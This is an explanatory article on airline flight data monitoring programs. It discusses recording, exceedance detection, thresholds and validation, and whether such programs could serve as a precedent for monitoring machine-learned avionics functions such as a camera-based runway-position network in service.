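# Flight data monitoring programs as a precedent for in-service machine learning monitoring

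## What flight data monitoring is, and why it is proposed as a model for machine learning

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine, non-punitive analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights. Airlines use it to find and reduce safety hazards. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). FDM analysts study flights that ended normally, rather than accidents, and look for events such as a steep descent or a slow take-off that did no harm but could have done on a shorter runway or in worse weather.

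Manufacturers are using machine learning to develop avionics functions, and testing before approval cannot show how such a function will behave in every condition it will meet. One response is to monitor the function in service, much as airlines already monitor their ordinary flights.

### How a program works

A convenient division into four steps comes from EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency).

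1. Equipment on the aircraft records flight parameters throughout the flight. A flight parameter is one recorded quantity, such as airspeed or flap position, sampled at a fixed rate.
2. The airline collects the recordings from its aircraft as a matter of routine, whether or not anybody noticed a problem.
3. Software processes the recordings and picks out abnormal values and deviations from operating procedures. An exceedance is a recorded deviation beyond a threshold set in advance.
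4. The airline acts on the findings: it identifies hazards, assesses the risks they carry, and checks that its measures against those risks are working.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998) reprints a report by the US General Accounting Office, an auditor working for Congress. In one case from the report, an airline's analysis confirmed that excessive descent rates on approach were significantly more common at a particular US runway than at others. The airline investigated and concluded that the air traffic control procedure there required pilots to descend more steeply than usual on final approach. It shared the finding with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and a modified approach procedure corrected the problem.

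The cause in that case was the procedure rather than any one crew's flying, and analysts found it by comparing many flights. The FAA wrote in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), an advisory circular for airlines, that pooled data had proved more valuable than the detailed record of a single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems.

"Non-punitive" has a fairly narrow meaning. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), an airline would not use information from the program to discipline a pilot, and an aviation authority would not use it to sanction the airline. The exceptions and legal arrangements vary by country.

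### From airline experiment to legal duty

FDM grew out of the flight data recorder (FDR), the crash-protected recorder that aircraft carry for accident investigation. US authorities mandated FDRs in 1958. The first ones captured six parameters: time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. Within a few years some airlines were reading the recorders without waiting for an accident. British Airways began in 1962, and Flight Safety Foundation also credits TAP Air Portugal with pioneering work in the early 1960s. In the late 1960s Trans World Airlines began reading a handful of parameters from approaches and landings when the recorders came in for maintenance. All Nippon Airways started in 1974.

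British Airways originally wanted to validate airworthiness criteria, the standards that an aircraft has to meet, against data from real flights. The practice therefore began as a check on assumptions about the aircraft. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the early systems captured airworthiness data and only later expanded to cover operations, including how crews fly.

US airlines were late to adopt flight data monitoring. Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, coined the term "flight operational quality assurance" (FOQA) in a study for the FAA completed in 1993. It defined FOQA as a program for obtaining and analysing data recorded in flight to improve crew performance, training, operating procedures, air traffic control procedures, airport design and maintenance, and the design and operation of aircraft. In 1995 the FAA began a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration project, under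 which it bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines. By the end of 1997 four US airlines had programs, compared with about 33 airlines elsewhere. The General Accounting Office found that the main obstacle among the large US carriers was uncertainty about who else might obtain the data.

The FAA's circular of April 12, 2004 left FOQA programs voluntary for US operators. An operator that runs one needs the FAA's approval only if it wants the regulatory protection against use of the data for enforcement.

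Elsewhere, opinion had moved towards making these programs mandatory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for aviation, made a flight data analysis program a standard from January 1, 2005 for operators of aircraft above 27,000 kg, a limit well below the weight of a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A320. A matching European rule took effect the same day. The EU requirement now covers aeroplanes above 27,000 kg in commercial air transport and certain offshore helicopters. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version of the aeroplane rule, *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*, requires an operator to maintain a program and integrate it in its management system. The program must be non-punitive and must protect the sources of the data.

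In 2025 EASA reported that its guidance on flight data monitoring set no minimum performance objectives for recovering, processing and analysing the data, and no minimum set of risks for a program to cover. It issued amendments that apply two years after their publication, so the precedent is still being revised.

### A function learned from data

Engineers usually develop avionics software by writing requirements, breaking these down into more detailed ones, and verifying the software against them. A learned function is an avionics function whose input-output behaviour engineers have instead fitted to data by machine learning and then frozen before approval. In supervised learning, they run labelled examples through a model, measure how far each output is from its label, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The resulting parameters determine the function's behaviour,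 as explicit rules do in conventional software, but nobody wrote them down as requirements.

Freezing means that the function does not keep learning in flight. The guidance in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) covers only models frozen at the time of approval. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, 2026, adds further techniques and more advanced automation.

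The concept paper describes a camera-based system, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean, that estimates the runway's position during landing. A high-resolution camera on the aircraft's nose takes pictures of the scene ahead. Conventional software prepares each picture, and a neural network detects the runway and then computes its geometry from a cropped image. Further conventional software turns that geometry into the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths the estimate over successive frames. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is to the side of, above or below the intended glide path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would. Each output comes with an uncertainty estimate and a validity flag.

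The system only advises the pilot, who decides and flies. EASA still assumes that it could contribute to failure conditions up to "Hazardous", the second most severe of four classes. Daedalean intended it for general aviation in daylight and good visibility. The EU's FDM requirement does not cover such flights, but an airliner could carry the same arrangement of camera, network and display. Other learned functions may reach airliners sooner. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun alerting as a possible first application, followed by traffic detection.

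### Why approval tests leave a gap

The input to the runway-position function is a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. At eight bits for each of three colour channels, there are 2 to the power of 6,291,456 possible images, a number with nearly 1.9 million digits. Almost all of these are meaningless noise that no camera over an airfield would produce. The rest are still far too many to test one by one, and no simple rule separates them from the noise.

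Testers therefore measure the function's error on a sample of images not used in its training and infer from it how the function will perform on future images. Machine-learning engineers call this ability to perform on unseen data generalisation, and EASA counts adequate confidence in it among the main challenges of approving a learned function. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) added that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements, so testers may not have a complete list of requirements to test against.

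An inference from a sample holds only for conditions like those of the sample, so the applicant has to state those conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range and distribution of operating conditions in which a learned function's performance is assured. For the runway-position function, the relevant conditions include altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. They also include image brightness and contrast, because the network's input depends on them directly. Dividing each of these eight conditions into ten bands gives 100 million combinations, and this count leaves out other conditions such as dirt on the lens or fresh paint on the runway.

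The word "distribution" in the definition matters as much as "range". Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs encountered in service and those assumed when the function was trained and approved. Let p(x) be the assumed probability of an input x, q(x) its probability in service, and e(x) the function's average error on that input. Tests estimate the mean error Σ e(x)p(x), but the mean error in service is Σ e(x)q(x). Even if e(x) stays the same, because the function is frozen and runways look as they did before, the second sum can differ from the first when q differs from p.

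Suppose, for illustration, that the function gives a poor estimate on 1% of images in high sun and 5% in low sun, and that the applicant assumed 10% of images would be taken in low sun. The expected rate of poor estimates is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. An airline that flies mostly winter evenings might take 40% of its images in low sun, and its rate would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. The rate has almost doubled, although the function has not changed and every image lies within the approved range of conditions. A more obvious kind of shift occurs when inputs fall outside that range, such as a runway under snow when the training data held none. The tests may give no estimate of the error on those inputs.

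A longer test campaign narrows the gap but cannot close it, because the applicant must fix p before service begins and can observe q only during service. EASA therefore suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment.

### The argument from precedent

Airlines already use FDM to learn from in-service experience. EASA's concept paper cites an FDM program as an example of how an operator could monitor the safe use of a system built with machine learning. The example concerns only how the crew uses the system. EASA treats checking for drifting inputs as a separate task, which the system's designer carries out as part of continuous safety assessment.

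The larger claim in the argument from precedent is that monitoring modelled on FDM can detect anomalous inputs and outputs of learned functions in service and get their causes corrected before an accident. This claim rests on five premises.

1. **Routine recordings reveal hazards that nobody reports.** FAA holds that FOQA can supply objective safety information "not otherwise obtainable". The General Accounting Office found that airlines had used it to identify problems previously unknown or only suspected.

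2. **Analysts can define these hazards in advance or discover them in the data.** Defining them means setting thresholds and counting exceedances. Discovery means searching for anomalies: flights, or parts of flights, that differ statistically from the rest, whether or not they crossed a threshold. Oehling and Barry, in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, argue that a system of expert-defined thresholds is conceptually unable to detect novel occurrences, and that machine learning can close that gap.

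3. **Protected use secures the crews' consent.** The recordings show how identifiable people did their jobs. In 1997 US airline officials and pilots' representatives agreed unanimously that data protection had to be settled. Both sides told the General Accounting Office that its absence was making unions reluctant to sign FOQA agreements and airlines reluctant to start programs.

4. **Findings lead to corrections.** FAA calls corrective action and follow-up a key element of FOQA. The corrections that Flight Safety Foundation lists range from extra crew training through revised procedures to redesigned equipment, and continued monitoring then shows whether they worked.

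5. **Airlines and designers can treat a learned function's inputs and outputs in the same way.** On this premise the brightness of a camera image is one more flight parameter, like airspeed, and a badly wrong estimate of the runway's position is one more deviation to look for, like a steep descent. Recording, thresholds, statistical search, protection and correction would all carry over from the monitoring of crews and conventional systems to the monitoring of the network.

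## How flight data are recorded and recovered

An airline can analyse only the data that its aircraft record and that it then retrieves. Every flight parameter is recorded and retrieved in much the same way. Airspeed, which even the first FDRs captured, is a simple example.

### From the sensor to the recorders

A pitot tube, which faces forward on the outside of the aircraft, picks up the pressure of the oncoming air. An air data computer compares this with the static pressure around the aircraft to compute an airspeed. It sends the value several times a second over a data bus, a cable that carries digital messages between the aircraft's systems. On the widely used ARINC 429 bus, each message is 32 bits long, and eight of those bits are a label identifying the quantity.

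A flight data acquisition unit receives messages from many buses and signals from sensors wired directly to it. It samples each parameter at set times and combines the values into one stream of bits. One copy goes to the FDR, which keeps at least the last 25 hours and overwrites anything older. The same stream, or a larger one that the airline has specified, goes to the quick-access recorder (QAR), which has no crash protection and is built so that the airline can retrieve data easily and often. CASA's *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), guidance from the Australian regulator, advises that the data for analysis include at least the FDR's parameters, with equal or better performance.

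The FAA's *Airworthiness and Operational Approval of Digital Flight Data Recorder Systems* (2010) recommends that the acquisition unit pick up each value as close as possible to its original source, with few components handling the data in between. It warns about values taken from cockpit displays, such as flight control positions, because display systems typically filter them to look smooth. The runway-position function has the same problem because conventional software smooths the network's estimates before the pilot sees them. A recording of only the displayed position could hide a single bad estimate, so the unit would also have to pick up the network's unsmoothed output.

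### Sampling rate, resolution and the data frame

A parameter's sampling rate is the number of times per second that the unit records it, and its resolution is the smallest change that the recorded value can show. Both depend on how much space the parameter gets in the data frame, the fixed pattern in which the unit arranges the stream.

Under ARINC 717, a long-established standard for recording flight data, a frame lasts four seconds and consists of four one-second subframes. Each subframe holds the same number of 12-bit words, from 64 in older installations to 1,024 in some newer ones. The first word of a subframe is a fixed synchronisation pattern, which lets software find where the subframe begins. The other words carry parameters. Airspeed might have one word in every subframe, which gives one sample per second. Vertical acceleration typically has eight words per subframe because it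 peaks very briefly at touchdown. A slowly changing quantity may need only one word per frame.

Twelve bits can represent 4,096 values. If the frame's designer spreads them over a range of 1,024 knots, each step is 0.25 knots, which is ample for airspeed. The sampling rate is more of a limitation. An aircraft approaching at 138 knots covers about 71 metres in a second, and a disturbance that begins and ends between two samples does not appear in that parameter's data. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), which covers FDM for offshore helicopters, lists inadequate sampling rate and resolution among the limitations of recorded data. It also states that the recorder and the pilot's instrument may take a value from different sources, and that aircraft do not record everything the crew sees.

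A common frame has 256 words of 12 bits in each one-second subframe. That is 3,072 bits per second, so a two-hour flight takes up about 2.8 megabytes.

### Download and decoding

Airlines used to rely largely on someone carrying the QAR's memory unit from the aircraft to a ground station. Many newer systems transmit the data over a secure wireless link after the flight. Others process some of the data during the flight, but EASA advises that the operator still needs to recover the complete raw flight data afterwards for in-depth analysis by its FDM team.

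The data arrive as a string of bits. To recover airspeed, for example, FDM software finds the synchronisation patterns, picks out the word assigned to airspeed and converts it into knots. If that word is 001000101000, which is 552 in decimal, the airspeed is 552 × 0.25 = 138 knots. The software needs a map of the frame that gives each parameter's position, the bits it occupies and the formula that converts them into engineering units. The FAA requires anyone applying for approval of a recorder system to document the conversion for each mandatory parameter.

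The decoding map has to match the aircraft and the date of the recording. If an engineer rearranges the frame and the airline keeps using the old map, the software may read some other quantity as airspeed. EASA therefore considers it an advantage if FDM software can export the decoding information in a standard format that retains the history of changes. A learned function would need a similar history of model versions. Two versions of a network can give different outputs for the same image, so an analyst who unknowingly pooled their outputs might attribute the effect of a software update to a change in the weather.

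### Why a camera stream does not fit

A single input image for the runway-position network is 6,291,456 bits. Sending it through a 256-word frame would take 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes, even if the frame carried no other parameter. A continuous stream of images would need far more capacity. The comparison below assumes, for illustration, that the network processes ten images a second and that the camera supplying it produces 30 full-colour pictures a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

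| Stream | Bits per second | Storage per hour | Multiple of the 256-word frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-word frame | 3,072 | 1.4 MB | 1 |
| 1,024-word frame | 12,288 | 5.5 MB | 4 |
| Network input, uncompressed | 62.9 million | 28 GB | 20,480 |
| Camera output, uncompressed | 1.49 billion | 672 GB | 486,000 |

Even if video compression shrank the camera's stream a hundredfold, the stream would still be nearly 5,000 times too large for the frame. Strong compression also discards detail, so an engineer who reran the frozen network on a decompressed picture might not reproduce the output it gave in flight.

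An ordinary solid-state drive can hold the 672 gigabytes that the camera produces in an hour. The obstacles are the data frame, the link to the ground and FDM software written for flight parameters. Sending that hour of output over a 50-megabit connection would take about 30 hours. A dedicated recorder that ran only during the approach would be much more practical, because three minutes of the neural network's input come to 1.4 gigabytes, which the same connection could carry in about four minutes. However, it would be new equipment alongside the existing recording chain rather than another parameter within it.

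FDM has never stored raw signals. Recorded airspeed, for example, is computed from pressures that may not be recorded themselves. This does little harm with airspeed, because engineers know the formula and can work back from a wrong value to its likely causes. They have no comparable formula for a neural network, so if one misplaces the runway, they will usually want to see the image it was given.

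### What could fit

Several smaller items could travel through the existing chain or close beside it:

- The function's outputs: lateral and vertical deviation, distance to the runway, the uncertainty estimate and the validity flag.
- An out-of-distribution score, a number computed from an input that rises as the input becomes less like the training data.
- Simple measurements of the image, such as brightness and contrast, which belong to the function's ODD.
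- The model version, which the frame needs to carry only occasionally.
- Short image extracts, stored as separate files with a time stamp that ties them to the frame.

Suppose the three position values, one uncertainty value and the score are each recorded four times a second, at 12 bits per sample. The flag takes one bit at the same rate, brightness and contrast take 12 bits each once a second, and the version takes 12 bits per frame. The total is about 270 bits per second, or 9% of a 256-word frame. An airline with a full frame would have to move to a larger one or drop other data. The FAA permits a partial remedy called interleaving, except where an operating rule forbids it. For example, the unit might record the left and right ailerons twice a second each and count the result as four samples of aileron movement. The FAA discourages interleaving unless the recorder lacks capacity.

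Image extracts are much larger. Ten network inputs take up 7.9 megabytes, almost three times as much as the whole two-hour flight in the frame, so the aircraft would have to select which images to save, perhaps those with a high score. That rule would miss cases where the network was badly wrong but the score stayed low. Saving a few random images from every approach would give engineers some chance of finding those cases too. Either way, most of the images would be gone before anyone on the ground thought of a new question, and recovering complete raw data is meant to prevent that loss.

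### Why airlines record whole flights

A count of events means little without the number of flights on which they could have occurred. If an airline finds 12 steep approaches at each of two airports, and its aircraft made 300 landings at one and 6,000 at the other, the rates are 4% and 0.2%. If the airline kept only the recordings with events, the two airports would look equally prone to steep approaches.

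EASA's guidance describes keeping data from all flights, along with the number of flights per aircraft and enough detail to calculate rates and trends. For each flight, the operator keeps selected measurements, such as the maximum torque during take-off. The distribution of these values across flights can reveal a drift before any flight deviates enough to count as an event.

To calculate event rates for a learned function, a designer also needs to know the total number of approaches flown in the same conditions. Suppose a designer receives only 50 recordings, all of high scores in low sun. The rate would be 10% if they came from 500 low-sun approaches, but 1% if they came from 5,000. The designer also could not tell what share of all approaches took place in low sun, and so could not check the distribution assumed at approval. Recording outputs, scores and image measurements from every approach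 would provide both figures and would require a few hundred bits per second.

Any event rate is less reliable when data from some flights are missing. If an operator makes 1,000 flights, recovers data from 800 and finds 8 with an event, the observed rate is 1%. That is a fair estimate for all 1,000 flights only if the 200 missing flights resemble the others. They may not, for example if most of them were made by one aircraft that had a faulty recorder and always flew to the same short runway.

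### EASA's minimum performance objectives

EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (December 2, 2025) sets numerical objectives to address these gaps. The figures below are the final ones for offshore helicopters. A separate annex sets conditions for the same steps in aeroplane programs, and its figures may differ.

- An operator of 20 or more helicopters should have valid data available for at least 80% of the flights made in the past 12 months. For a smaller fleet the share is 60%. Helicopters with fewer than 50 flights in that period do not count.
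- The operator should be able to identify a failure to collect data from any one helicopter within 22 calendar days, or before that helicopter makes 10 more flights. It should correct the failure within 120 days of learning of it.
- FDM software should process at least 80% of collected flights within 22 calendar days, or before the same aircraft has made 10 further flights.

Without the objective for individual aircraft, an operator of 20 equally busy helicopters could meet the fleet objective of 80% by recovering data from every flight by 16 of them and none from the other four. Even with it, the limits are fairly loose. An operator could receive no data from one helicopter for 22 + 120 = 142 days without breaching the time limits. A large-fleet operator that only just met the recovery and processing objectives would have processed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its flights on time, and a small-fleet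 operator 48%.

The decision also covers retention, and according to EASA its conditions apply to both raw flight data and the analyses of FDM events. An analyst who corrects an algorithm needs the raw data to rerun it on old flights, because a stored list of events still contains the old algorithm's mistakes.

The amendments apply from January 1, 2028. EASA allowed the two-year delay because operators may have to change procedures, update software and revise agreements with flight crew representatives. The objectives are part of the "acceptable means of compliance", non-binding standards that operators use to show they meet the binding rule.

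The equipment condition starts later still and applies to helicopters that receive their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after January 1, 2029. Within 90 days of starting to operate one, the operator should ensure that the FDM data include every parameter the FDR must record, and verify that their range, sampling, accuracy and resolution meet the industry standard for recorders. Documents from the manufacturer or installer can serve as evidence. The condition would cover a learned function's outputs only if regulators added them to the parameters the FDR must record. Otherwise, collecting them would be the operator's choice.

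## Exceedance detection: finding deviations defined in advance

After an airline recovers and decodes a flight's data, its FDM software runs a library of algorithms on the data. Each algorithm looks for one kind of deviation defined in advance, such as a heavy landing or an approach flown too fast. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists this exceedance detection as one of three techniques that a program should use, alongside statistics and measurements taken on every flight.

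### The parts of an event definition

An FDM event is a detection that the software produces when the recorded data meet an algorithm's conditions. A complete definition settles five things:

- which flight parameters the algorithm uses;
- the flight phase in which it looks for the deviation;
- the threshold that a value has to cross;
- how long the value has to stay beyond the threshold;
- the severity level, which usually depends on the size of the deviation.

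Some exceedance definitions need little more than a threshold, such as the flight manual's limit on engine temperature. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, most also specify a flight mode, an aircraft configuration or a condition related to the payload. On approach, for example, an airspeed of 160 knots is unremarkable 15 miles from the runway but too fast for many airliners at 1,000 feet, so a threshold on speed alone could not distinguish the two cases.

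### Excessive speed at 1,000 feet

An aircraft that arrives too fast may touch down hard or run off the end of the runway, and airlines commonly check speed at 1,000 feet, when the crew still has time to abandon the approach. Let V(t) be the airspeed recorded at time t, T(t) the target speed for the approach, and h(t) the height above the runway. The excess speed is

e(t) = V(t) − T(t).

Suppose an airline chooses thresholds θ of 10, 15 and 20 knots for low, medium and high severity, and a minimum duration of three seconds. During the approach phase, the software produces an event at a given level if there is some time s for which

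e(t) > θ and 950 ≤ h(t) ≤ 1,050 feet, for every sample t from s to s + 3 seconds.

At one sample per second, the condition has to hold for four samples in a row. Here is an invented trace:

| Time (s) | Height (ft) | Airspeed (kt) | Target (kt) | Excess (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048 | 151 | 138 | 13 |
| 1 | 1,035 | 153 | 138 | 15 |
| 2 | 1,022 | 155 | 138 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,009 | 154 | 138 | 16 |
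| 4 | 995 | 159 | 138 | 21 |
| 5 | 982 | 155 | 138 | 17 |
| 6 | 969 | 152 | 138 | 14 |
| 7 | 956 | 149 | 138 | 11 |

The excess is above 10 knots throughout, which meets the condition for low severity. It is above 15 knots in the four samples from second 2 to second 5, which meets the condition for medium severity. Only one sample is above 20 knots, so the approach does not reach high severity. The software records a single medium-severity event that begins at 1,022 feet and has a peak excess of 21 knots. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-02* (2024), the draft of the amendments adopted in 2025, proposed that the software also supply the aircraft's position, the date and time, the flight identification and the registration where the data allow. An analyst can then match the event to weather records and crew reports.

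*Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017) applied a published version of this event to an unnamed airline's flights in Europe. The widely used rule has a single checkpoint and records an exceedance if the airspeed at 1,000 feet is greater than the target plus a tolerance. In the invented trace, the sample nearest to 1,000 feet happens to be the one with an excess of 21 knots, so a checkpoint rule would rate the approach as high severity based on one reading.

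To avoid this, Janakiraman compared the speeds over one nautical mile on either side of the checkpoint. This was meant to keep flights with a sustained excess and drop those that noisy data or wind had briefly pushed over the limit. About 500 flights by Airbus A319s and A320s met the definition in about 15 months. Two nautical miles take 48 seconds at 150 knots, so this test is far more demanding than a three-second one. It suits a researcher who wants clean examples, but an airline that requires its crews to be at the right speed by 1,000 feet would probably also want to know about an approach that was too fast there and had slowed down by 800 feet.

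### Choosing a threshold

Some thresholds come directly from the flight manual or the airline's operating procedures. For others, EASA advises operators to first work out which ranges of values correspond to normal operations. The threshold should then catch deviations beyond normal piloting practice. If it catches only the severe ones that the crew must report or that call for an unscheduled inspection, the airline learns about a trend late.

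Lowering a threshold catches more of the deviations that matter, but it also produces more events that don't matter. Suppose that over 10,000 approaches, the excess speed at 1,000 feet follows a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation of 5 knots. Suppose also that experienced pilots reviewing all 10,000 would pick out 100 that deserved follow-up. A few of the 100 have only a modest excess, but a tailwind or a short wet runway left little margin. The table leaves out minimum duration and assumes each event takes 15 minutes to review.

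| Threshold | Events | Deserving follow-up | False events | Missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kt | 1,590 | 98 | 1,492 | 2 | 398 hours |
| 15 kt | 230 | 80 | 150 | 20 | 58 hours |
| 20 kt | 14 | 13 | 1 | 87 | 4 hours |

The right row for an airline depends on how much harm a missed deviation could do and how many hours its analysts have. Janakiraman describes an airline with 280 aircraft and about 1,000 flights a day that flags about 900 exceedances, not counting the mildest severity level. If that is a daily figure, as the wording suggests, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 225 hours a day. EASA notes that a small FDM team typically has one or two people.

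Severity levels ease the problem by letting an airline count all its events but individually review only those at the higher levels. However, the levels measure the size of the deviation, and EASA warns against treating them as levels of safety risk. Flying 21 knots too fast before landing on a long dry runway may be less dangerous than flying 16 knots too fast before landing on a short wet one.

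The minimum duration is a similar choice. If the airline in the worked example required five seconds instead of three, the same approach would produce a low-severity event instead of a medium-severity one.

An airline can also remove false events by making the definition more specific. For example, the UK CAA says the software can apply different rules at airports where aircraft approach more steeply than usual to reduce noise over populated areas. This makes sense where the steeper path is intended and safe, but the same adjustment can hide a hazard. If the US airline that traced steep descents at one runway to an air traffic control procedure had dismissed them as false events and raised its threshold there, it would have removed the evidence that led to a change in the procedure.

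Thresholds also go out of date when an airline changes its procedures. During consultation on the 2025 amendments, some respondents objected that the draft did not stress the need to follow up on event definitions and thresholds. EASA replied that adapting them is part of how an operator manages any change, and added an explanation to its guidance. EASA found that many operators use the algorithms supplied with their FDM software and adapt them little or not at all. An analyst who wants to adjust a definition usually needs many past flights to test it on.

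### Event validation

Event validation is the check that an FDM event really happened and was not produced by bad data or a faulty algorithm. EASA also has the analyst determine whether the event reflects a deviation that was abnormal in the circumstances of that flight.

In the worked example, an analyst would examine second 4, when the airspeed rises from 154 to 159 knots in one second before falling back to 155 in the next. If the aircraft itself had sped up by 5 knots in a second, the accelerometers would have recorded an acceleration along its length of about a quarter of gravity. If they recorded no such acceleration and the speed over the ground was steady, the cause was either a gust or a faulty reading. A second, independent airspeed sensor can help to tell these apart, because a gust would normally affect both sensors. If the reading at second 4 is discarded as faulty, there are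 no longer four consecutive samples above 15 knots, and the event drops to low severity.

Low sampling rates also cause errors. EASA gives the example of a main landing gear sensor that the aircraft records only every four seconds. At 150 knots an aeroplane covers about 310 metres in that time, so an algorithm that looks for late touchdowns could misplace the touchdown by that distance. A recorded warning may also be too vague to interpret. Terrain warning systems, for example, have several modes, and analysts often can't work out what happened if the recording doesn't show which one was active.

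An algorithm can produce errors even when every recorded value is correct. Bogotá's airport lies about 8,360 feet above sea level. If an algorithm uses altitude above sea level instead of height above the runway, no approach to Bogotá will have a sample near 1,000 feet, so the algorithm will never produce an event there. An algorithm that uses the wrong target speed for the aircraft's weight will produce events on normal approaches.

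EASA's conditions for offshore helicopters give priority to significant FDM events, meaning circumstances that might affect the aircraft's airworthiness and the largest deviations from standard procedures. Operators should validate at least 80% of these events within 15 days of first detecting them. The software may have taken up to 22 days to process the flight, so a crew could hear about an event 37 days afterwards even if the operator meets both time limits. That is slow by the reasoning EASA gave in its draft, where it explained that an operator needing a report from the crew should preferably ask within a few days, while the crew's memory of the flight is fresh.

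False events also affect the crews whose flying they describe. According to EASA's summary of the consultation comments, respondents wanted a caution against sharing unvalidated data because sharing it would damage crews' trust in the program.

Analysts validate only the events that the software has flagged, so validation can remove false events but cannot find missed ones. To find out how many deviations a definition misses, the airline could check whether fast approaches reported by crews also appear as events, or review a random sample of flights with no events.

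### Single events, rates and routine measurements

An analyst who reviews an event wants to know why it happened. In one high-speed approach that Janakiraman examined, the event definition covered only the aircraft's excessive speed as it passed 1,000 feet. Earlier, when the aircraft was 13 miles from the runway, the speed reference was set too high. It was corrected about five miles later, and the airspeed began to fall, but the flaps, which slow an aircraft down, were then extended late.

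Comparing many flights showed that crews on the high-speed flights usually set their final flaps late. About 85% of the normal flights had their final flap setting one nautical mile before the 1,000-foot checkpoint, compared with 12% of the high-speed flights. Janakiraman cautions that the late flaps may not have caused the high speed; crews may have delayed them because they were already too fast.

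A rate, such as the number of events per 1,000 flights, lets the airline compare airports or follow a trend, but it also varies by chance. Suppose an airline has 23 high-speed events in 1,000 approaches in spring and 36 in 1,000 in summer. The rate has risen by more than half, but two counts of this size typically differ by about 8 through chance alone (the square root of 23 + 36), so a difference of 13 is suggestive but not conclusive. Guidance that EASA adopted in 2025 accordingly recommends that an FDM analyst have at least a basic knowledge of statistics.

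Routine measurements can answer such a question sooner, because every flight contributes a value. If the airline stores the excess speed at 1,000 feet for each approach, it can compare the two seasons' averages. With the bell curve used above, a rise in the mean from 5 to 6 knots increases the expected number of events from 23 to 36 per 1,000 flights. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages of 1,000 flights each is about 0.2 knots, so a 1-knot rise is easy to detect. The analysts would see that the whole fleet was flying slightly faster, which points to a common cause, such as a changed procedure, rather than carelessness by individual crews.

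The UK CAA suggests further comparisons of this kind, such as touchdowns on short and long runways or how quickly pilots raise the nose at high and low take-off weights. These measurements do not depend on a threshold, but somebody still has to decide which ones to store and compare.

### The take-offs at Bogotá and Kuusamo

On March 11, 2017, an Air France Airbus A340 had a serious incident on take-off from El Dorado airport in Bogotá, Colombia. In its 2019 report, the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, recommended that EASA, together with national authorities, ensure that European operators add to their programs the indicators needed to monitor take-off performance, "at the very least, long take-offs".

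After a serious incident involving a Boeing 737-800 at Kuusamo, Finland, on December 1, 2021, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch similarly recommended in 2022 that the UK CAA encourage all British airlines to use algorithms that detect precursors relevant to take-off performance. A precursor is a condition or smaller deviation that tends to come before an accident.

Checking individual parameters against limits can easily miss poor take-off performance. Before departure, the crew obtains the thrust to set and the speed at which to raise the nose, based on the aircraft's weight, the runway, the temperature and the wind. If the weight entered is too low, or the pilot raises the nose too slowly, the aircraft uses more runway than planned. It may still not exceed any limit in the flight manual, because the thrust is within the engines' range, the speed is high enough to fly, and the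 nose rises to a normal angle. Software that checks only these values against their limits would detect no exceedance, even if the wheels left the ground just before the end of the runway.

An event for long take-offs therefore has to combine several items. One possible definition uses the runway remaining at lift-off:

R = L − x₀ − Σ v(t)Δt,

where L is the runway's length, x₀ is the distance from its beginning to the point where the aircraft starts its take-off run, v(t) is the speed over the ground, and the sum runs from the start of the take-off run to lift-off. The airline might set the threshold at R < 300 metres. An aircraft that needs 2,300 metres on a 3,000-metre runway has 700 metres left if it starts at the beginning. If it joins the runway from a taxiway 500 metres along, it has 200 metres left and triggers an event. The algorithm thus needs a runway database and an accurate starting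 position as well as flight parameters. If the aircraft records the moment of lift-off only to the nearest four seconds, the error at 150 knots could be as large as the threshold itself.

Ordinary FDM software can do all of this, but an airline has to think of doing it. EASA cited the Bogotá incident and a 2018 incident involving a Boeing 737-800 at Amsterdam as evidence that an operator may fail to detect an adverse trend if crews do not report the occurrences and its FDM program does not monitor them. A crew cannot report a long take-off it does not notice, so in such a case both safeguards fail.

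Routine measurements might have helped, because an analyst who compared them across flights could find a habit of raising the nose slowly without defining an event for it. The UK CAA's examples include take-off weight, the speeds at which the nose comes up and the wheels leave the ground compared with the planned speeds, and the maximum rate at which the nose rises. The list does not include the runway remaining at lift-off, so an airline that stored only the listed values would lack the most direct measure of a long take-off.

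### Shared catalogues and a minimum set of risks

Airlines can address the problem by sharing definitions, so that each can look for deviations that another has already encountered. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum publishes a guide to implementing precursors, and the British recommendation after Kuusamo named it. By then, anyone could look up which take-off precursors to monitor, but airlines still had to be persuaded to use them. EASA's *GM3 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* refers operators to the forum's documents as examples of good practice, but operators do not have to follow guidance.

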